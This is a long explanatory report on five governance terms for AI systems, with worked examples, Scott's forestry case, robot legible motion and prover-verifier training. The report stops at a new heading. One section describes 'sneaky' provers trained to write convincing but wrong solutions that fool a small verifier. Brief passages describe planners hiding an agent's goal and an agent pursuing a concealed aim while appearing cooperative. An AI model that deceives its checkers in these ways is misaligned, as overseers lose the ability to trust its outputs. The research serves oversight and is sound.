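# Legibility, transparency, explainability, interpretability and contestability: what each means and what each secures

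## Five words and why they get used for one another

Legibility, transparency, explainability, interpretability and contestability are properties that people ask of systems that make decisions or help to make them, such as a bank's credit score or a welfare agency's fraud detector. People who write about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the five words together and swap one for another without saying so. This causes trouble because a system can have one of these properties and lack the rest. For example, a bank can publish every line of a scoring program that none of its customers can read, and a customer can understand why the bank turned her down but have nobody to complain to.

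The rest of this report uses five working definitions. In the third, "model" means the part of a system that computes an output from an input.

- Legibility is how readily a particular observer can read off what they need to know from what they see.
- Transparency is the availability of true information about a system to people outside it, whether or not they can understand it.
- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model itself gets from input to output.
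- Explainability is the capacity to supply an account of a system's output to someone who asks why it occurred.
- Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, before someone who can change it.

These definitions are stipulations, and many competent people use the words differently. Görge, Haedecke and colleagues write that the literature, from academic papers to regulations and technical standards, has no widely accepted definition of transparency. Some authors use the word to mean that one can trace where the data came from, others that a developer discloses what the system can and cannot do, and others only that users know they are dealing with a machine. Görge and colleagues add that, as a result, documents set different requirements under the same name.

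### What the official texts mean by them

Four official documents give a fair picture of the disagreement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of independent experts set up by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one with the force of law.

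The sources differ first on which terms include the others. The High-Level Expert Group on AI treats transparency as the broad term, covering traceability (keeping records of the data and processes behind an output), explainability, and communication (telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what it can do). PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a page from a European project on research ethics and law, quotes the group's guidelines as covering "the data, the system and the business models". The last item extends to the organisation's own choices. In the wording PANELFIT reproduces, an organisation should also be able to explain how far the system shapes its decision-making and why it deployed the system. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist organisations use to assess themselves, also divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication.

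The AI Act has much the same arrangement. Its Recital 27 is in the preamble, which guides how courts read the Act but creates no duties. The recital, as quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, defines transparency as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", while telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limits, and informing affected persons of their rights.

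By contrast, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework chapter that defines these terms, distinguishes them by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* puts two of the words under one heading but defines them separately, after acknowledging that transparency "carries multiple meanings".

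Sources also disagree, less visibly, about whether a system counts as transparent when nobody understands it. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, even if they do not know they are interacting with one. That definition does not require them to understand the information, yet two sentences later NIST credits transparency with "promoting higher levels of understanding". For the OECD, transparency includes enabling people to understand how a system is developed, trained and operated. This is partly why the OECD does not generally extend transparency to source code. Code may be a trade secret, but it may also be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome, which would be irrelevant if transparency were only disclosure. The AI Act also ties transparency to understanding. The European Commission's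 *Article 13*, the official text of the Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems, requires enough transparency "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output".

These words get used for one another partly because "transparent" has more than one meaning in ordinary English. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* lists two dictionary senses. An object is transparent when one can see clearly through it, and a process is transparent when it is open to inspection and free from secrets. Anyone who looks through a pane of glass can see what is behind it, but someone who inspects an open process may not understand what they find. The Institute's definition of transparent AI includes both senses, and so makes interpretability a part of transparency.

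The confusion is worse for explainability and interpretability, because the documents come close to swapping their definitions. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of an output given what the system is for. It suggests addressing poor interpretability by telling people why the system made a particular prediction. Under the working definitions above, the labels are nearly reversed, since interpretability means following the mechanism and explainability means giving an account to someone who asks why.

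Academic usage does not settle the definitions. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 publications on the AI Act and human-centred AI. It says explainability lets people learn why a system produced an output even if they cannot understand how, whereas NIST assigns the "why" to interpretability. It also treats transparency as covering both explainability and interpretability, and cites the expert group's 2020 work for that division, although the group's checklist has no heading for interpretability under transparency. NIST's own definitions have changed too, so the meaning of "interpretable" in a NIST document depends on the year. Its October 2021 draft taxonomy of AI risk (NIST, 2021) based transparency on whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance, explainability on whether people can easily understand the model's operations,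 and interpretability on whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

The remaining two words hardly appear as official terms. Legibility is used mainly in robotics and political theory, and none of the four documents has a heading for it. Contestability tends to appear as a purpose that another property serves. The OECD wants affected people to have information that lets them challenge an output, and lists this under transparency and explainability. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) note in *Two Means to an End Goal* that the expert group's 2019 guidelines instead place redress, meaning accessible ways to remedy an unfair effect, under accountability, which is a separate requirement from transparency.

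Schmude and colleagues trace part of the confusion to differences between fields. Technical researchers in explainable AI, design researchers and legal scholars use the same terms but do not necessarily mean the same things by them. Without a shared vocabulary to rely on, Schmude's team interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI and asked each to devise categories and sort 40 cards into them. The cards named ways to explain or contest a decision.

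### Open to whom, about what, for which task?

A reader can ask three questions about each use of the five words: to whom is something readable or open, about what, and for which task? These questions are needed because no definition will make all these authors use the words the same way, and two documents that use the same word can differ on all three. The table gives the answers for the four official texts.

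| Document | To whom | About what | For which task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle | People who deal with a system or whom its outcomes affect | That AI is in use; how developers build, train and run it; the main factors behind an outcome | Making informed choices; challenging an outcome |
| Expert group's guidelines, in PANELFIT | Laypeople, regulators, researchers, practitioners and end-users | The data, the system and the business model | Knowing that one faces a machine, and choosing a human instead where fundamental rights call for it |
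| NIST framework | People who interact with a system, knowingly or not; its operators and overseers | What happened, how, and why | Debugging, monitoring and audit; redress for wrong outputs |
| AI Act, Article 13, from the European Commission | Deployers | Purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, limits | Interpreting the output and using it appropriately |

Article 13, the transparency rule in the last row, requires the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) to inform the organisation that uses it (the deployer), not the people at risk. The provider must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could lead to harm. The instructions must also cover its performance on particular groups of people "when appropriate", and its ability to supply information that helps to explain an output "where applicable".

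According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble, transparency is meant to address the "opacity and complexity" of some systems and to help deployers meet their own obligations. (Opacity, here and below, means that an observer does not know or understand how a system works, whatever the reason.) Article 13 is not written for the person the system decides about, whom lawyers and researchers call the decision subject. The rights to contest a decision and to receive an explanation are set out elsewhere in EU law. Article 13 is not yet in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which covers products that already fall under EU safety law.

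So a company could comply fully with Article 13 and call its system transparent, while a refused applicant could call the same system a black box. Both would be right, because they would have different people and tasks in mind.

### Correction in four steps

The most common task in these documents is putting right what has gone wrong. The OECD speaks of challenge, NIST of redress, and Calvano and colleagues of intervention. Correction, as used here, covers all three and has four steps: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, judging that cause against a standard, and changing it. The third step is needed because a cause is not necessarily a fault. This division into steps is the report's own and does not come from a statute or standard.

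Each step requires something different. To notice a problem, a person needs some idea of what should have happened or how other people fared. Finding the cause takes access to the system and often technical skill. Judging the result takes a standard, and people may disagree about which one applies. Making a change takes authority, which the other three steps do not supply. In large organisations, one person seldom does all four. If any step fails, the fault remains. An engineer may know which line of a program produces a result but have no view on whether the result is fair, and a regulator may be sure that it is unfair but lack the power to order a repair.

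An invented lender, also this text's own device, gives the steps something to work on. The lender scores each applicant by a fixed rule. It gives 4 points for every year in the current job, takes off 15 for every missed payment on record, and adds 30 points for an address in postcode group A or 10 for an address in group B:

score = 4 × (years in job) − 15 × (missed payments) + (30 for postcode A, or 10 for postcode B)

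An applicant needs 20 points to pass. One applicant gets 12 points for three years in her job, loses 15 for one missed payment on record, and gets 10 for living in postcode group B. Her score is 7, so the lender refuses her.

The applicant could challenge this result on two grounds. The first is that she paid on time and somebody recorded the payment wrongly. Without that entry, she scores 12 + 10 = 22, which is a pass. The second is the rule itself. The gap between the two postcode groups is 20 points, which equals five years in a job and exceeds the deduction for a missed payment. With a clean record, an applicant in group A passes on her first day at work, with 30 points, while one in group B has to wait two and a half years. With a group A address, our applicant would have scored 27 and passed even with the false entry on her file. The lender may reply that repayment rates differ between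 the two areas. A critic may answer that an address can stand in for income or ethnicity, and that nobody should be penalised for their neighbours' habits.

The four steps go differently for the two faults. In both cases the applicant knows that the lender has refused her, but that alone does not suggest an error, since lenders correctly refuse people every day. If she learns that a missed payment lowered her score by 15 points, she is well placed to see the mistake, because she knows her own payments better than the lender does. The mistake is easy to judge because a bank statement shows whether she paid. A clerk with access to the file can then correct it.

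The postcode rule is harder at every step. An applicant who sees only her own score may never notice that people in the other group get different ones. If she does, and traces the difference to the 20-point gap in the rule, she still has to argue that the gap is wrong, using a standard of fairness that the lender may not share. A clerk cannot change the rule. Only whoever sets the lender's policy, or a court or regulator with power over the lender, can do that.

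Correcting the first fault can also leave the second undiscovered. Once the lender deletes the false entry, our applicant gets her loan and has no reason to ask about postcodes. Her neighbour in group B, who has two years in a job and no missed payments, scores 18 and gets no loan, but would score 38 in group A.

Even the official definitions give the lender a wide choice of what to offer as an explanation. Under the OECD's, an organisation may give the main factors, the deciding factors, the data or algorithm that produced the result, or the reason a similar case ended differently. Our lender could name the three factors, single out the missed payment, print the formula, or tell her that a person with the same record in group A would have passed. All four explanations would be true, but only the last would make the effect of the postcode rule clear to her, and none would include the fact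 that she had paid on time.

### Two arguments

Much writing on AI governance assumes that some kind of openness leads to correction. Calvano and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, write that transparency "can guarantee" effective human oversight and allow people to intervene when harm threatens. Schmude and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which organisations achieve transparency by making outputs explainable to decision subjects, giving them the information they need to contest a decision. They are cautious about this chain and list obstacles that include trade secrets and governance processes closed to outside challenge.

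Such passages rest on two arguments. The argument from disclosure is that if the people who run a system disclose how it works, outsiders will understand it and so be able to correct it. The argument from explanation is that if each output comes with an explanation, the people it concerns will understand the decision and so be able to correct it.

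## Legibility to an observer

A letter is legible if its reader can make out the words, which depends on both the reader and the handwriting. Political theorists call a society legible if officials can count and administer it. Roboticists call a machine's movement legible if it shows where the machine is heading, and researchers on language models (AI systems that produce text) call written reasoning legible if someone else can check it. All three uses fit the working definition of legibility, but they differ in who is looking and why.

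### Legible to an administration

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" its political meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials who govern a large territory cannot know each village as its inhabitants do. Scott argues that they therefore simplify what they govern until an outsider can count it, compare it with other places and manage it from an office.

A name that is legible to one observer can be nearly useless to another. Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, because it leads to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Local people learn from either name where the road goes, which is what they most need to know about it. But four other towns nearby each have their own Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher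 who hears that name cannot tell where to send the crew. The state's name, Route 77, solves the dispatcher's problem but doesn't indicate where the road goes.

The book's opening chapter, excerpted in Barnes & Noble's *Seeing Like a State* (2020), uses scientific forestry as its model case. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony looked for ways to forecast income from the crown's forests. One of them, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants through a sample plot to put a nail in every tree they passed, using five colours of nail for five sizes of tree. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could count the trees of each size by subtracting the leftovers. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained, and foresters drew up tables for estimating the stock, growth and yield of a whole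 forest.

The tables left out almost everything except timber. Villagers also used the forest for grazing, thatch, fruit, firewood, medicine and game, none of which appeared in the figures. At this stage, though, the officials had simplified only their records, and the forest was as mixed and untidy as before.

Foresters then cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The tables had described the old forest roughly, but they described the new one well because the foresters had planted it to match. Scott remarks that, at the limit, nobody would need to look at the forest, since an official could read it from the maps and tables in his office.

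For a long time this worked. The first generation of spruce grew quickly and reversed the decline in the wood supply, and forestry schools in other countries copied the method. Villagers immediately lost the grazing and food that the old forest had provided. The foresters' losses came later, since one crop of trees can take eighty years to mature. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes puts the fall in production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott traces most of the damage to the simplification. Without underbrush and dead wood, the forest lost insects, birds and mammals that had helped to build the soil, and pests that specialise in spruce now had nothing but spruce around them.

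Making the forest legible therefore harmed it in two ways. Officials left things that mattered out of their records, and they then removed those things from the forest itself. Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, emphasizes the second harm. Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by rearranging society so that they can know it, and they often do learn much of what they need for their purposes.

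People under observation sometimes change what the observer measures. France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows from the 1790s until 1917, because an assessor could count these from outside to estimate a house's size. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as possible, so the count was no longer a good guide to size. According to Scott, this harmed the health of the rural population for more than a century.

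Our lender sees its applicants in a similar way. It records only each person's years in a job, missed payments and postcode group, so a woman with plenty of savings who has just left a job to start a business looks like someone with no years in work. An applicant who knows the rule may also stay in a job she wants to leave, because each year there adds 4 points. Scott applies his argument to large companies as well as states, but says a company's simplifications have to be profitable.

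It is less clear how far one can generalise from the forest. David Laitin, a political scientist who admired the book, objected in a 1999 review that Scott had picked his cases from the whole of history and made little attempt to weigh evidence against his thesis. The cases show how simplification can do harm, but not how often it does. Being legible to the state can also help people, as it would someone injured on Route 77. The economist Brad DeLong, in a reply that Cato Unbound summarises, argues that a state cannot protect places and people it cannot see.

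Scott's officials read their subjects, whereas the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé asked for legibility in the opposite direction in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). The EU's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Malgieri and Comandé argue that this should mean information the individual can understand, and they use "legibility" to mean transparency combined with comprehensibility. On their account, it covers both how an algorithm works (its architecture) and how an organisation uses it (its implementation).

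For the applicant who scored 7, the architecture would be the formula and the pass mark of 20. The implementation would include whether a clerk ever overrides the score and how a refusal affects her next application. She could fully understand the formula and pass mark without knowing anything about how they are implemented. The "right to legibility" is the two scholars' interpretation of the regulation, which does not grant it in those words.

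### Legible to someone watching a robot

Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table together, and two cups stand close to each other. The person wants to know which cup the robot is reaching for early enough to take the other one. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that making intentions clear is different from moving as people expect, and that the two often conflict. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot that moved as people expected would also make its intentions clear.

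*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the fullest account. It defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer who sees it "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". Predictable motion is motion that matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People who open a friend's diary expect the friend's usual scrawl, so neat writing there would be legible but unpredictable.

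When two cups are close together, the most predictable way to reach for one is in a straight line. But the first part of a straight reach looks much the same for either cup. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can tell sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand cup, although nobody would have expected the swing.

To put numbers on this, Dragan and Srinivasa model what an observer infers. They start from an idea in psychology, the principle of rational action, according to which people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A cost function C measures inefficiency. It might be the length of the path, for example. The observer has watched the hand move from a start S to a point Q and considers how probable each goal G is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

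P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(G) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the hand moved. P(path so far | G) is the total probability of the routes from S to G that begin with the path the observer has seen. In the model, a route's probability is proportional to exp(−C), so a route becomes exponentially less likely as its cost C rises.

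Adding up every possible route is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest route stand in for all of them. If V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest route from Q to G, the formula becomes

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

This compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far with the cost of the best route from the start. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it disappears when one scales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the goals were equally probable at the outset, P(G) disappears too, which leaves

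P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

In other words, a goal becomes more probable the closer the hand has come to it.

In an invented example, cost is the length of the path. The hand starts at (0, 0), and the two cups are at (−1, 3) and (1, 3). Both cups are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. The robot wants the right-hand cup. The table compares three routes when the hand has moved one unit up the table. On each route, the hand goes straight to the point in the first column, then straight to the cup.

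| Hand is at | Distance to right cup | Distance to left cup | Probability of right cup | Length of whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1), on the straight path | 2.11 | 2.40 | 0.57 | 3.16 |
| (1, 1), on an exaggerated path | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 3.41 |
| (5, 1), on an absurd path | 4.47 | 6.32 | 0.86 | 9.57 |

On the straight path, the observer can do little better than guess, with a 0.57 probability of getting the right answer. The exaggerated path is about 8 per cent longer and raises that probability to 0.70. If the cups stood half as far apart, the probability on the straight path would be only 0.52 at the same height.

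Dragan and Srinivasa turn both properties into scores. A path's predictability is exp(−C), which in this example falls by about 22 per cent between the straight path and the exaggerated one. Its legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

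Here f(t) is a weight that shrinks as time passes, such as the time remaining. A planner can start from the most predictable path and adjust it in small steps to raise this score. The optimisation produces the exaggerated swing without anyone having programmed it.

The last row of the table shows a flaw in the model. By the formula, a hand that wanders far to the right before coming back makes its goal clearer than either of the other two. A real person would probably wonder whether the robot had broken down. The formula cannot represent this doubt, because the cost of the path so far has dropped out and the probabilities of the two cups must add up to 1, leaving none for "neither". In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore let the planner exaggerate only within a "trust region", the set of paths whose cost stays below a limit.

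Legible motion has other limits. With three cups in a row, any swing to the side suggests an outer cup, so the most legible route to the middle one is the expected straight reach. If there is an obstacle, the planner may move the hand closer to it than an observer would expect, to help the observer tell two goals apart.

### What people inferred from the robots

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on people in two online experiments. The first compared a path that scored higher on predictability with one that scored higher on legibility. Three characters performed both paths: a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head the researchers had cropped out of the video so that viewers could not take cues from the eyes. They recruited 432 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tested the two properties on separate groups.

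In the predictability test, participants knew the goal. They drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well the two matched on a scale from 1 to 7. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones. In the legibility test, participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. Wrong guesses received no points, and right guesses received more points the earlier they came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 points and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

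Both results matched the model's predictions, but the effects were small, with the choice of path accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's responses in each case. With HERB, however, participants did not find the straight reach any more predictable than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they would expect HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The model's predictions depend on what an observer counts as efficient, and for an unfamiliar machine this seems to vary from person to person.

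The second experiment tested the ceiling on cost. The researchers made seven versions of the dot's path, from no exaggeration to a ceiling of 320, and showed each to a different group. They recruited 320 people and kept 297 responses. This time the differences between versions accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation. Legibility rose until the ceiling reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly at 320, although the researchers had expected it to.

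The researchers suspected that their measure was missing something, because with the most exaggerated path most people either guessed near the start or waited until the end. So they showed 90 more people only the first half of the movement and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. People guessed more accurately and confidently at a ceiling of 40 than with no exaggeration or with a ceiling of 320. At 320 they were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The article prints two p-values, 0.28 and 0.45, for differences that it describes as significant. These look like misprints, but they are a reason to put less weight on those two comparisons. The experiments support the claim that some exaggeration helps people read a robot's goal and that too much confuses them, though the evidence that too much confuses them comes from the smaller follow-up.

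### Legible, explicable and predictable plans

A robot's movement is a simple case, because most people expect a hand to take a short route. Researchers in automated planning study longer sequences of actions, such as a robot's route through a building or the order in which it does its chores. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, found that this field used "legible", "explicable", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. They proposed the following distinctions:

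- A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer would expect, given a goal the observer knows.
- A plan is predictable if the observer, who again knows the goal, can tell how the rest of it will go.
- A plan is legible if it narrows down which goal the agent is pursuing.

An agent that moves across a grid and cannot go backwards can illustrate both legible and explicable plans. If there are three places it might be going, a legible plan starts with a move that makes sense for only one of them. If the observer knows the destination, an explicable plan goes straight there. A robot with an arm that sticks out might have good reason to take a longer route to avoid hitting a wall, but an observer who does not know about the arm will find the detour inexplicable.

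A plan can be explicable without being predictable. If two routes are equally short, the observer would accept either but cannot tell which one the robot will take until it commits to one. An inexplicable plan can also become predictable once it is under way. After the robot has started on a detour, there may be only one way to finish it, so the observer can predict the rest of a route they would not have expected.

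These definitions only partly match the earlier ones. Dragan and Srinivasa call behaviour predictable when it matches what the observer expects, which is closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues nevertheless list the 2013 work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa under predictability. Both groups agree that legibility concerns the goal.

Some planning researchers call this property transparency. Chakraborti and colleagues cite MacNally and colleagues, who call a plan "transparent" if it reveals the agent's goal. This is much less than transparency in the sense used here, since a robot that turns early towards its destination reveals only where it is going. Its owner may still keep the software, training data and test results secret. A regulator who read that a delivery robot used "transparent planning" would be wrong to conclude that anybody could inspect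 it.

Chakraborti and colleagues add that a planner can use the same model of the observer to hide a goal. Research on "privacy" and "security" in planning covers methods for doing this, such as choosing actions that fit several goals for as long as possible. To make an agent show or hide its goal, designers have to know what the observer believes about the agent, including its abilities and possible goals. People's expectations differ widely for complicated tasks, and Chakraborti's team doubt that a model built from many people's feedback will suit any one of them.

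### Legible to someone checking an answer

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a reader can try to check each step. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. This OpenAI paper is still the standard reference for this use of the word, though its models and problems date from 2024.

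The researchers first showed how reasoning can become hard to check. They trained a model on grade-school maths problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Only a correct final answer earned a reward, whether or not people could follow the solution. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several different ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

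To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget. It stood in for a human less capable than the system they are checking.

Training ran in rounds with two stages:

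1. The researchers trained the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it scored correct ones higher.
2. They trained the prover to write solutions that the verifier scored highly. At random, they prompted it to be either "helpful", in which case a convincing solution earned a reward only if it was correct, or "sneaky", in which case it had to be incorrect.

After each round, they added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarted training for both models, so later verifiers trained on the mistakes that earlier ones had missed.

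One sneaky solution concerns two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution adds up the rooms correctly and explains why the number of gallons should be rounded up, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and concludes that the flatmates need four gallons and owe $100 each. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. Every other step is right, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

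Kirchner and colleagues design the training to meet two conditions borrowed from the theory of mathematical proof. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. The researchers prove that, in an idealised version of the game, these conditions hold exactly when the players reach an equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing strategy. Real neural networks only approximate this. The researchers tested soundness by training new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, and these provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds.

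The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover and on the reward. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing budget. An alternative reward failed when it put the assigned role, correct or incorrect, ahead of how convincing the solution was. The researchers think this happened because the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any arithmetic.

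The verifier stood in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. They gave 75 paid contractors 45 seconds per problem to judge whether a solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors became slower and less accurate at checking solutions from the model trained only for correctness. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the original model, which had not been trained for correctness, although the helpful prover solved more of the problems.

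This is good evidence that training against a small verifier can help people check simple maths under time pressure. It is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because the incorrect solutions in the main human study were ordinary failures of the provers, and the sneaky ones appeared only in a pilot with ten contractors. In the pilot, people caught fewer errors in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers warn that practice or fatigue could have affected the result. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce in the fields where people most need help checking.

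Training for legibility reduced accuracy. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the helpful prover solved about 60 per cent of the test problems, against about 80 per cent for the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suspected that it was partly avoidable, because the model worked out its answer in the same text that the reader used to check it. They suggested that one model might solve the problem and another write up the solution.

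Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's final answer. As in the earlier work, they also trained a sneaky version to argue for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translated solutions got 56.9 per cent, so making the solutions checkable lost almost no accuracy. A prover they trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3 per cent.

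The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which might explain much of its low score. They used small, old models and showed that a second model can rewrite a solution without losing accuracy. They report that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but they ran no study with people, so whether the solutions are easier for a human to check remains open.

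Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. This usage could mislead, because in this report an explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. A translation can match the solver's answer and still be unfaithful in this sense, since the translator may reach that answer by different steps.

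### Readable behaviour with an unknown mechanism

A Prussian forester, a person clearing a table with a robot and a contractor with 45 seconds to judge a sum each need to find something out and have limited means of doing so. Something legible to one observer for one task may not be legible if the observer or the task changes. The forester's tables helped the treasury forecast its income, but they didn't help a villager who wanted to know where to graze a cow. The observer can also be an AI system. In the prover-verifier experiments it was a small model, and when many AI systems work together, any of them may be an observer of the others.

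The observer does not have to know how the thing works in any of these cases. The foresters knew how much timber to expect without knowing what kept the soil fertile. Someone who sees the robot's hand swing to the right can infer which cup it is reaching for, but cannot tell whether the software calculated the swing to be legible, replayed a recording or relayed the movements of a remote human operator. Even the inference about the goal is limited because, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, an agent may do what the observer expects while pursuing a different goal. For example, a robot that fetches the right cup might also be filming the kitchen.

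Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction for written reasoning. A legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is right while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". This is often enough for a maths problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how they found it. But a clear and correct solution may still be an inaccurate record of how the model got its answer. To predict whether the same model will go wrong on the next problem, a reader would need to know more about the model itself.

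Legible behaviour mostly helps people notice a fault, which is only part of correcting it. A person who sees the robot reach for a full cup can stop it in time, but an engineer still has to find out why it chose that cup.

Suppose our lender showed every applicant her total in large type as soon as she applied, and our applicant saw that she had 7 points and needed 20 to pass. That would be perfectly legible for deciding whether to try another lender. But an applicant in postcode group A with two missed payments and a year and nine months in her job would also score 7, for different reasons. So our applicant cannot learn from her total that either a clean record or a group A address would have got her the loan.

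## Transparency as disclosure

Legibility depends on an observer, but information can be available even if nobody reads it. The working definition of transparency therefore keeps the everyday sense of being open to inspection and drops the metaphor of seeing through glass. In computing, that metaphor can mean nearly the opposite of disclosure, because engineers call a component "transparent" when people can work without noticing it.

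The metaphor also leads people to expect too much. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, trace the ideal of transparency to the Enlightenment hope of studying society by the methods of natural science. A Swedish law of 1766 gave publishers a right of access to government records, and in the 1790s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Ananny and Crawford find similar reasoning in modern demands to open up algorithms. Observation is supposed to produce insight, which produces the knowledge people need to govern a system and hold it to account. Transparency as defined here provides only something to observe, which is the first step.

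### Which kinds of opacity disclosure removes

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from examples.

Disclosure removes secrecy by definition, but a published program remains opaque to applicants who cannot read code. Disclosure may still help them indirectly, because a programmer can now read the code and tell them what is in it.

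Scale and form are harder to overcome through disclosure. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a model that was trained on 100,000 past loans and weighs hundreds of details in combination. Even if the lender published the whole model, its own engineers might be unable to say why one applicant scored badly. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way people reason. Training adjusts many numbers at once to reduce the model's errors, and nothing in that procedure makes the result correspond to ideas such as "reliable" or "short of money".

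The philosopher Joel Walmsley similarly distinguishes "outward" transparency, about a system's relations with its developers and users, from "functional" transparency, about its inner workings. He thinks functional transparency is often much harder to achieve, and proposes relying on contestability where it can't be achieved.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

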